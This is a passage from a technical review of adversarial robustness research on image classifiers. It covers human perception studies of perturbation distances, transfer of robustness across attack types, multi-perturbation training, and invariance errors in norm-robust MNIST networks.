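Other experiments test the stricter kind of similarity, that people cannot tell two pictures apart. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train classifiers against changes with a small LPIPS distance, and first checked whether that distance matched what people notice. Each test pair consisted of an ImageNet photograph and an altered version of it. Participants recruited online saw the two images for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, and said whether they were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair.

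The study used seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two of them, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), limit the LPIPS distance itself. The table gives the share of answers in which participants said the pictures were different. For pairs of identical pictures, the share was 4.1%.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, at 2, 4 and 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
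| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial distortions | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, at LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, at the same limits | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these shares with the average LPIPS distance for each attack. The correlation was 0.94 when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet. LPIPS matched people's answers better than L2 did, even when it used an untrained network.

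This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of attack, but the correlation is between averages, with at most 21 points for the seven attacks and three strengths. Suppose three attacks have two pairs of images each. In the first, the pairs have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and 30% and 10% of people notice the change. In the second, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, and 60% and 40% notice. In the third, they are 0.7 and 0.9, and 90% and 70% notice. The averages are 0.2 and 20%, 0.5 and 50%, and 0.8 and 80%, which correlate perfectly, but within each attack fewer people notice the change in the pair with the larger distance. A perturbation set needs a distance that works for single pictures, because an adversary can search each ball for a picture on which the distance is wrong.

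The last two rows of the table suggest that this is a real concern. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limits, but at a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. Part of the gap may arise because PPGD uses less of the allowed distance.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) compared 15 measures of image similarity, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of how real individual altered pictures looked. No measure tracked the ratings reliably across the six attacks they tested. The most consistent one, TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 for one recolouring attack but stayed below 0.3 for the other five.

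Noisy ratings explain part of the low correlation. For one attack, participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 pictures, fewer than two per picture. But pictures from an attack called AdvPP had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation for them was still only 0.10. Unlike in Laidlaw and colleagues' test, people rated each picture without seeing the original. A distance could measure the difference between two pictures well and still be a poor predictor of whether one of them looks tampered with.

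### Recent detection studies

Estimates of how often people notice changes of up to 8/255 vary widely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 but spotted most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of altered pictures at a limit of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They wrongly flagged more of the unaltered pictures at 8/255 than at 16/255, so some of the 27.4% may be guesses. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side and did no better than chance at 4/255.

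Differences in procedure probably account for much of this. Redgrave and Czajka first showed people an example of a strongly altered picture, then showed each person the same bird in five versions, from clean to 8/255, which gave them good practice at spotting the pattern. The pictures and the attacks differed too, and an attack under an L∞ limit can spread its change smoothly or make it look like grain.

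A second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compared four attacks at the same L∞ limit of 16. Ten people looked at 40 altered pictures and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. This shows that changes with the same L∞ limit can differ a lot in how visible they are. The percentages are not detection rates, because people had to pick half of the pictures.

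Fazlija and colleagues studied six attacks that don't limit how much pixels can change. Three recoloured the picture and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers would accept an attack as imperceptible only if they could show that the average ratings of real and altered pictures were within 0.2 of each other. This is stricter than the usual test of finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study had too few participants.

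All six attacks failed, though AdvPP came closest to passing, with average ratings of 0.59 for real pictures and −0.52 for altered ones. However, it fooled the network on only 8.1% of pictures. A recolouring attack that fooled it on 92.2% had the widest gap in ratings, from 1.03 to −1.69. The network was adversarially trained, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes. Participants did not name what the pictures showed, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the original labels still fit the altered pictures.

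### Whether small changes sway people

People may also respond to an adversarial change without noticing it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw pictures only briefly made more errors on adversarial versions than on clean ones. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives this loss of accuracy as about 10% for exposures of 60 to 70 milliseconds. The 2018 experiment included a control with the same perturbation flipped upside down, to check that the extra errors were not simply due to added noise.

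Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same picture, one altered to push a network towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. When changes were limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards "cat" on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A network not used to generate the changes chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

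The effect is reliable but tiny, and it appears when both answer choices are odd. When people had to name the picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The label copied for training therefore usually remains correct after such a change, even if the picture looks very slightly more like something else.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that at an L2 distance of 30, image changes designed with an adversarially trained network altered about 90% of people's category reports, while changes designed with an ordinary network had little effect. The paper calls these changes low-norm, but 30 is ten times the radius used to train the network. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for such networks, a distance of 30 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255. The difference between the two kinds of network at the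 same distance fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks on a robust network can change what people see.

Other studies have tested whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), an attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture, and 87% of participants identified the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the broader claim that people and networks agree. In its experiments, agreement was weak, depended on which pictures and answers people were offered, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for such factors. Guessing a network's answer also doesn't mean sharing it, since someone can see why a network might call a patterned patch a bird without thinking that it is one.

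### Whether an attacker needs to hide the change

Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies to all the detection studies. If real attackers seldom need to hide their changes, it matters little whether people notice a change of 8/255. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, doesn't need to hide that the video is cropped, because viewers don't mind.

One reply is that detecting an attack can prevent its harm. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person wearing a disguise at an airport to mislead a face-recognition system. A guard who sees through the disguise can detain the person, whatever the system's output. Redgrave and Czajka make a similar argument for systems with human operators, who can spot a strongly altered picture and work out why the model failed. They conclude that robustness to the smallest changes matters most. Both arguments hold only where somebody looks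 at the input in time, and both rest on imagined situations rather than records of actual attacks. Sharif and colleagues also acknowledge attacks in which the input need not resemble a real picture, such as meaningless patterns that a model classifies as street signs.

Even when a guard is watching, the guard usually has no original to compare with, so the attacker needs a picture that looks natural. This is easier to make than one that nobody can tell from the original. Fazlija and colleagues used this standard when they showed each picture alone. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) applies it to traffic signs with simulated damage, which 32 people rated for realism alongside real signs and the results of two other attacks. A convincingly worn sign can differ from the clean one in ways that anybody would see side by side.

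Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two sets of changes that a defence might cover. The first contains only changes that people cannot perceive. The second contains any change that leads a classifier and people to label the picture differently, including a conspicuous patch stuck on a photograph. They chose the first set, so their timed comparison suited their purpose. It does not show whether LPIPS puts the patched photograph closer to its original than to a picture of something else.

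The objection is weaker against Sharif and colleagues' main results, because their participants reported what the picture showed, not whether someone had altered it. A wrong label makes a training example misleading whether or not the attacker was trying to hide anything. If Gilmer and colleagues are right about attackers, the distance Słowik and Bottou asked for would have to reflect whether a change alters the correct label, instead of whether people can see the change.

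## Training experiments with sets that leave out harmless-looking changes

A pixel ball leaves out harmless changes such as slight warps and small shifts in colour. This would matter little if training inside the ball also protected a network outside it. Researchers test this by training a network against one type of change and attacking it with others. Training inside the ball also helps against some changes the network did not see in training, but the resulting networks usually still fail against an adversary who can choose among several types.

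### Training on one attack and testing on others

Laidlaw and colleagues trained copies of the ResNet-50 image network on CIFAR-10, each against a single attack, and then tested every copy against four attacks. Two of the attacks limited the size of the pixel changes, one to 8/255 in the L∞ norm and the other to 1 in the L2 norm. The third, a spatial attack, warps the picture slightly by moving pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts. Like a small shift or rotation, this usually takes the picture outside the L∞ ball. The fourth, a recolouring attack, replaces each colour with a nearby one throughout the picture.

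The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly. The last column gives union accuracy, the percentage of pictures a network classifies correctly under every attack in the list. It cannot exceed the network's lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
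| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

The L∞ network classified 49.0% of pictures correctly under the attack it had trained on, but 4.8% under the spatial attack and 1.0% under all four attacks. Replacing the norm with a more natural type of change did not help, because the networks trained on warps or recolouring resisted the attack they had trained on but failed against nearly all the others.

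Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same test on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and added a JPEG attack, which alters the frequency values that the JPEG format stores for small blocks of a picture instead of the pixels directly. Union accuracy over the five attacks was 0.5% with L∞ training and 12.3% with L2 training.

Union accuracy is a harsh measure, since a single successful attack is enough to lose a picture, and it hides a good deal of transfer. The L∞ network for CIFAR-10 did better under recolouring than under the attack it had trained on. On ImageNet-100, the L2 network was 56.6% accurate under the JPEG attack and 41.0% under L2 attacks. Over the three attacks that it had not trained on, the L2 network for CIFAR-10 averaged 33.6%, while the ordinary network was close to zero on all of them. (Laidlaw and colleagues give the L2 network a lower average, 25.3%, apparently because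 they divided the sum of three accuracies by four.)

Both successes probably occurred because the attacks' sets overlap with the pixel balls. A recolouring attack limits how far each colour can move, which roughly caps the change to each pixel value. JPEG's conversion from pixels to frequencies roughly preserves Euclidean length, so a small change to the frequencies is also small in L2, even if it is large at a few pixels. That would explain why L2 training helped so much more than L∞ training against the JPEG attack on ImageNet-100, where the L∞ network scored only 10.8%.

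### Larger balls and stronger attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested a wider range of strengths on ImageNet-100, using 32 attacks that covered L∞, L2, L1, JPEG changes and elastic warps, a kind of spatial attack. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training under L∞ attacks, but higher accuracy under all the other types. Training on strong warps made networks more resistant to strong warps but less resistant to every other type of attack. Leaving a type of change out of the perturbation set can therefore make a network more vulnerable to that change than a different kind of training would.

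The choice of attack strengths can distort such comparisons. Testing mild L∞ attacks alongside severe warps will make warps look more dangerous. Kang and colleagues recommend a range of strengths for each attack, starting where training against that attack reduces accuracy very little and ending where the attack greatly reduces accuracy even after such training, or where the pictures begin to confuse people.

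They built this principle into a benchmark in a second paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). For each attack, they add up a network's accuracies at six strengths, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that training on that attack can achieve, and multiply by 100. If the network's accuracies add up to 1.5 and the best accuracies add up to 3, the score is 50. The benchmark averages this score over six attacks that the defender is not supposed to train on: L1, elastic warps, JPEG changes, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a patterned texture called Gabor noise.

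An ordinary network scored 14.0 on average, and L∞ training at 4/255 raised this to 42.3. Increasing the radius to 16/255 lowered the average to 37.5, although the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1. Enlarging the ball is therefore an unreliable way to cover the harmless changes it omits, and the larger ball may also contain pictures with a different meaning. L2 training did best, with an average of 50.7 and substantial gains against every attack except fog.

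These figures are good evidence that norm training is useful beyond its own perturbation set. But they are ratios to what dedicated training achieves, so 50.7 does not mean the network classified half of the pictures correctly. On a harder benchmark that reports plain accuracy, the same kind of training looks much weaker.

### Eight unfamiliar attacks and a check with people

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark for a much later version of the 2019 paper. The rebuilt benchmark uses the full ImageNet collection and eight main attacks. Some of these are new, including overlays of wood-like rings or coloured polygons, blocky pixelation, and a "glitch" effect that greys the picture and shifts the colours in horizontal bars. In each case the adversary adjusts the details of the distortion to fool the network.

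Kaufmann and colleagues also had four raters label each altered picture and took the majority vote. The table compares the raters' accuracy with that of three ResNet-50 networks, in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary training | L∞ training, 8/255 | L2 training, radius 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 93.4 |
| Elastic warp | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| Wood rings | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 91.4 |
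| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 80.2 |
| Polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 93.0 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 92.6 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| Gabor noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 93.4 |
| Average | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | about 91 |

People were 95.4% accurate on the unaltered pictures, so most of the attacks lowered their accuracy by only a few points. The comparison slightly favours people because they answered multiple-choice questions about a subset of the classes. Even so, the changes were plainly visible and mostly preserved the pictures' meaning, yet the norm-trained networks failed on the great majority of the altered pictures. The Glitch attack is a partial exception, because people called 16% of its pictures corrupted or ambiguous.

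The benefit of norm training also depends on an attacker optimising the distortion. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the attacks without optimisation, the ordinary network averaged 55.2% accuracy and the L∞ network 40.6%. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 76.1% to 54.5%, which probably explains much of this difference. L∞ training at this radius could therefore do more harm than good for a camera that faces bad weather but no adversary.

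The choice of network can matter as much as the perturbation set. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, averaged 19.2%, more than either norm-trained ResNet-50, even though an L∞ attack at 4/255 fooled it on every picture. DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, scored highest at 27.7%. That score may be too high, because the benchmark's eight main attacks use projected gradient descent. In an L∞ test, projected gradient descent left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy, but stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced this to zero.

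According to *Position* (2024), a paper on defences against unfamiliar attacks, there is little theory about when robustness will carry over. The experiments suggest that it carries over best when the new change is also small in the training norm, when an adversary has optimised it, and when the training radius is moderate. These patterns come from a few benchmarks and don't guarantee robustness to a new attack.

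### Training on several types of change

One remedy is to list more types of change and train on all of them. DRO then takes the worst case over the union of several perturbation sets. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested two ways of doing this. The "max" strategy attacks each training picture in every listed way and trains on the version with the highest loss, which approximates the worst case over the union. The "average" strategy trains on all the altered versions equally.

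The max strategy worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. With L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and L1 changes of up to 2,000/255, networks trained on only one of the two types reached 71.0% under L∞ and 66.2% under L1. A single network could therefore be expected to reach a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and the max strategy reached 61.1%. When Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞ changes with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, the strategy reached 65.7%, against an expected maximum of 71.0%. Training on L∞ alone gave union accuracies of only 16.4% and 8.7% on these two combinations. Adding types to the perturbation set thus recovered most of the lost accuracy, leaving it about five percentage points below the expected maximum.

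Tramèr and Boneh proved that some pairs of changes conflict more deeply in a simple statistical model. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and d weak features that each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features for an example labelled +1 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

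An L∞ adversary with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the mean of every weak feature but can barely move the strong one. An L1 adversary with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists L∞ changes but not L1 changes, while one that uses the sum of the weak features resists L1 changes but not L∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 1/2 across the two attacks, which is no better than giving every example the same answer. They add that such data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem does not show that photographs must produce the same conflict.

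Digits were harder than colour photographs. On MNIST, networks trained on one norm reached 91.1% under L∞, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2, but the max strategy's union accuracy over the three was only 52.4%. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of no use to an attack. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which defends well against small L∞ changes, but L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels past the threshold. Gradient-free attacks found these changes, while the attacks used in training missed them because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

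An adversary can also combine the listed types of change. A union of perturbation sets contains each type separately but leaves out many of their combinations. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation and shift with a weaker L∞ change, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. A person who can still identify what is in a tilted picture and in a faintly noisy one can presumably do so when a picture has a little of both changes.

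Laidlaw and colleagues applied the max strategy to all four attacks on their CIFAR-10 list. Union accuracy rose to 21.4%, compared with 4.6% for the best norm-trained network. The broader training weakened the defence against each pixel norm, lowering accuracy to 25.7% under L∞ and 30.5% under L2. It also gave little protection against LPA, an attack outside the list that searches within an LPIPS limit. Under LPA, the network classified only 1.1% of pictures correctly. LPA's absence from the list explains only part of this failure, because LPA is an exceptionally strong attack and even networks trained on LPIPS-limited changes reached at most 9.8%.

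Both strategies run a separate attack for each type at every training step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of types. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this took too much computation on ImageNet-100, so they picked one attack at random at each step. This gave a union accuracy of 0.9%, compared with 12.3% from L2 training alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether training against a longer list of attacks helps with attacks outside the list. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, joint training on L∞ and L2 took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, a method that learns to generate noise for training against several norms scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. They also raised the score of an L∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4% by adding PixMix, an augmentation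 method that involves no adversary. This gain suggests that more varied training pictures help even when nobody has listed the attacks in advance.

### Robust classifiers and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, norm training has done best when the new attacks are also norm-based. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets with different losses and procedures, in 1,440 configurations. All of them used training against L∞ changes of 4/255. The tests covered clean pictures, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and random corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best configuration was more than 80% accurate in all five tests.

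Configurations that ranked high in one test also tended to rank high in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. Some of that agreement may arise because certain pretrained networks do better on all the tests. The corruptions included elastic distortions, but no adversary optimised them. The study also did not test adversarial warps or recolouring, which had defeated the earlier L∞ networks or exposed differences between them.

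Defences that clean a picture with a generative model before classifying it show similar transfer. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for ADBM, which was fine-tuned only on L∞ attacks. ADBM was 49.6% accurate under L1 attacks and 63.3% under L2 attacks, modestly better than the 44.3% and 60.8% of DiffPure, an older method without that fine-tuning.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that new training objectives, larger networks, ensembles and training on several types of perturbation have brought only limited gains. Larger networks and ensembles also need too much computation for practical use.

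*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which link pictures to text, on a much broader range of changes. Six were "robust CLIP" models, versions of the widely used model CLIP that had been fine-tuned on adversarial pictures. One test used photographs of objects with misleading words on them, such as a handwritten label naming something else. Robust CLIP was 31.6% accurate in this test, worse than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model with a different training loss and different data, did best in nearly all the tests.

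Robust CLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was 34.2%. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassify them, though people label about 90% of them correctly. Since the photographs are unaltered, the result may reflect a general loss of accuracy more than a gap in the perturbation set. The misleading words are a closer example of a harmless change, because a label stuck on a mug leaves the mug in plain view but changes the pixels underneath far more than a small L∞ ball allows.

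## Training experiments with sets that include changes of meaning

A perturbation set that is too wide includes images that people would label differently from the originals, but training still uses the original labels. A network that fit these examples perfectly would make invariance errors, meaning it would keep its prediction when the correct label had changed. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such errors in real networks and concluded that norm-robust classifiers are more vulnerable to them than ordinary classifiers.

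### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier that gives every picture the same label is unaffected by attacks but misses every change of meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues give a more realistic example, a digit classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely alters the rounded picture, and the classifier is very robust in L∞. But people can easily see a grey stroke with brightness 0.49 on a black background, and rounding erases it. Jacobsen and colleagues produced pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical once rounded.

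They also studied an artificial task in which points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and it is almost 100% accurate on test data. An adversary can cause a sensitivity error by moving a point around the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner one. The adversary can also cause an invariance error by pushing a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so a researcher who ran only one kind of attack would miss the other kind of error.

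### Moving a digit towards another class

Jacobsen and colleagues used an automatic attack on real digits. Tramèr and colleagues used it again in 2020, with larger changes and more tests. The attack does not use the network under test, so people need to label the altered digits only once, and the same set can test every network. The L0 version has four steps.

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all training digits with a different label.
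2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Pick the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy various combinations of clusters into the 8, and keep the candidate that an image generator trained on digits rates as the most plausible 3.

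Many of the differences between an 8 and a 3 don't affect which digit the image shows. Leaving these differences out halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The simpler L∞ version picks a similar digit from a suitable class (a 1 always moves towards a 7 or a 4) and shifts every pixel towards that digit's value by at most 0.3 or 0.4. At 0.3, a new stroke on a black background has a brightness of 0.3, and a white stroke that should disappear still has 0.7. At 0.4, these values are 0.4 and 0.6, and it becomes much harder to tell which strokes belong to the digit.

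One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

### What forty people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Their labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

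| Attack | Images that changed label for people |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% probably doesn't follow the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues say that people agreed on the original label for 34 of the 100 L0 images and reached no consensus on 18, which with 55 successes would make 107 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same 34 and 18 but only 48 successes, for a total of 100. The 55 seems to include images for which a new label merely got the most votes, and that looser rule also decided which images were used to test networks. Similarly, the earlier paper reports that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the L∞ images at 0.3, but its table of success rates gives 21.

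The hand-made images are better evidence of what the ball contains. Someone who tried to change the digits succeeded about a quarter of the time at 0.3, the radius at which Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network, and nearly always at 0.4. So ε\*, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, is at most 0.4 for most digits and at most 0.3 for a substantial minority.

### How often networks agreed with people

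Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to six networks. The table shows how often each network's output matched the new label that people had chosen. An asterisk marks images outside the bound the defence was designed for.

| Network | L0 | L∞ at 0.3 | L∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0-Sparse | 38% | 19%\* | 27%\* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
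| Adversarial training, L∞ at 0.3 | 56%\* | 0% | 16%\* |
| Adversarial training, L2 at 2 | 27%\* | 5%\* | 19%\* |

L0-Sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. ABS (Analysis by Synthesis) measures how well a generative model of each digit can reproduce the picture, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white.

Every defended network agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Seven of the fifteen comparisons are marked with an asterisk. In these, the defences did not violate any claim made for them, though the networks still missed a change that people saw. The other eight are direct evidence about the perturbation sets. The network adversarially trained at 0.3 had 92% accuracy under L∞ attacks of that size, which is excellent by the usual measure, but it never gave the new label when a perturbation of the same size had changed an image's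 meaning for people. Binary-ABS kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled images.

The networks did worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because all these images had changed their label for people, and a network is less likely to change its prediction when the change to the image is smaller.

The numbers of images are small. At 0.3 there were only about 21 successful images, so the gap between 33% and 14% is about seven images versus three. The comparison also depends heavily on the undefended baseline. The L0 results for the five defended networks are identical in the two papers, but in 2019 the undefended network's labels matched people's only 54% of the time, slightly less than those of ABS or the L∞-trained network. The 2020 baseline, a standard image network called ResNet-18, scored 80%. On the L∞ images, the 2019 baseline scored 0%, so no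 defence could score lower. Jacobsen and colleagues' general conclusion was therefore stronger than their table supported.

A fairer comparison trains the same architecture in different ways. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for a small network of the type that Mądry and colleagues had used. After ordinary training, its labels matched people's on 80.0% of Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made images. After adversarial training at 0.3, they matched on 57.9%, while the network's accuracy under ordinary attacks rose from 0% to 88.9%.

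### A guarantee about the original label

Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, since a stronger attack might succeed where the training attack failed. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks whose robustness can be proved. Each of their certificates guarantees that the label of one picture does not change under any allowed perturbation, whereas a certificate for a Wasserstein ball bounds an average loss.

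Their method starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the L∞ ball and calculates the range of possible values in each layer of the network. Suppose that the score of the recorded digit exceeds that of a rival by 2a − b, where a and b are two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.3. The lead is then 0.9. If each pixel can change by 0.1, the lead can change by at most (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so it stays between 0.6 and 1.2 and the rival cannot win. In a deep network, these simple ranges soon become much too wide, so Zhang and colleagues combined them with a tighter bound calculated backwards from the output. Training then minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound.

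On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, they could not verify 12.06% of the test digits, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 88%. Tramèr and colleagues tested a pre-trained model from this work and give its guaranteed accuracy as at least 87%. They ran it on all 100 automatically generated images at 0.4, including those whose label had not changed for people. The model gave 96 of them the original label, well within the guarantee, but agreed with people on only 63%. It can have agreed with people on a new label for at most the four images where it departed from the original.

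The model agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made images. A model that always kept the original label would get the same result, because people changed their label for 88% of these images. The 12% is better understood as an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, by human labels, for those 50 digits. It does not measure accuracy on typical altered digits, because somebody drew these images to change their meaning.

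The proof still correctly shows that for at least 87% of test digits, the model gives the recorded label to every picture within 0.4 of the original. It includes no premise about what people see in those pictures, so it is a mistake to read the result as robustness in the ordinary sense, which also requires the recorded label to be right for all of them. If a picture of a 5 lies within 0.4 of a verified 3, the proof guarantees that the model will call the 5 a 3. A better verification method could not remove this error and could only prove that it occurs for more digits.

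### The effect of the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with the same architecture at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, and another series at L1 radii from 0 to 15. They used L1 as a stand-in for L0, which is awkward to train against. The larger the radius, the less often the networks agreed with people on the relabelled images. This trend is the most direct evidence that the training caused the errors, because little else varied within a series.

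Ordinary robustness extended only to about the radius used in training. A network trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate under attacks at 0.3 but only 7% accurate at 0.4. The insensitivity to meaning extended beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on images at 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues report that even training below 0.1 had some effect.

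That last result does not quite fit the idea that wrong labels in the perturbation set cause invariance errors. A ball of radius 0.1 around a handwritten digit probably contains few pictures that people would relabel, so the training labels were mostly right. The network seems to have learned to ignore faint changes in general, including faint strokes that change which digit is shown. A radius small enough to preserve every label would therefore not fully prevent invariance errors, at least on MNIST, although the errors did become more common as the radius grew.

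### Augmentation and relabelled examples

Rotating and shifting the training digits may help, because a network trained only on tidy, centred digits can rely on features that people do not use. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that slightly rotates and shifts a digit, then adds an L∞ change. For each digit, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran a 40-step attack on each, and kept the worst result.

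They expected training at a large radius to be difficult because their own attack also aligns digits and then alters their pixels, so the network must learn to give many such pictures their old label. As expected, training at a radius of 0.25 or more worked only when they started at 0.2 and raised the radius in steps. The resulting networks matched people's labels on the relabelled images at 0.4 more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

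Another remedy is to add relabelled pictures to the training data. Rauter and colleagues had ten people label 500 automatically altered digits and used the most common answer as each digit's label. The table gives results on clean digits, on digits under ordinary L∞ attacks at 0.3, and on the hand-made images that had changed meaning.

| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary attacks | Changed meaning |
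|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
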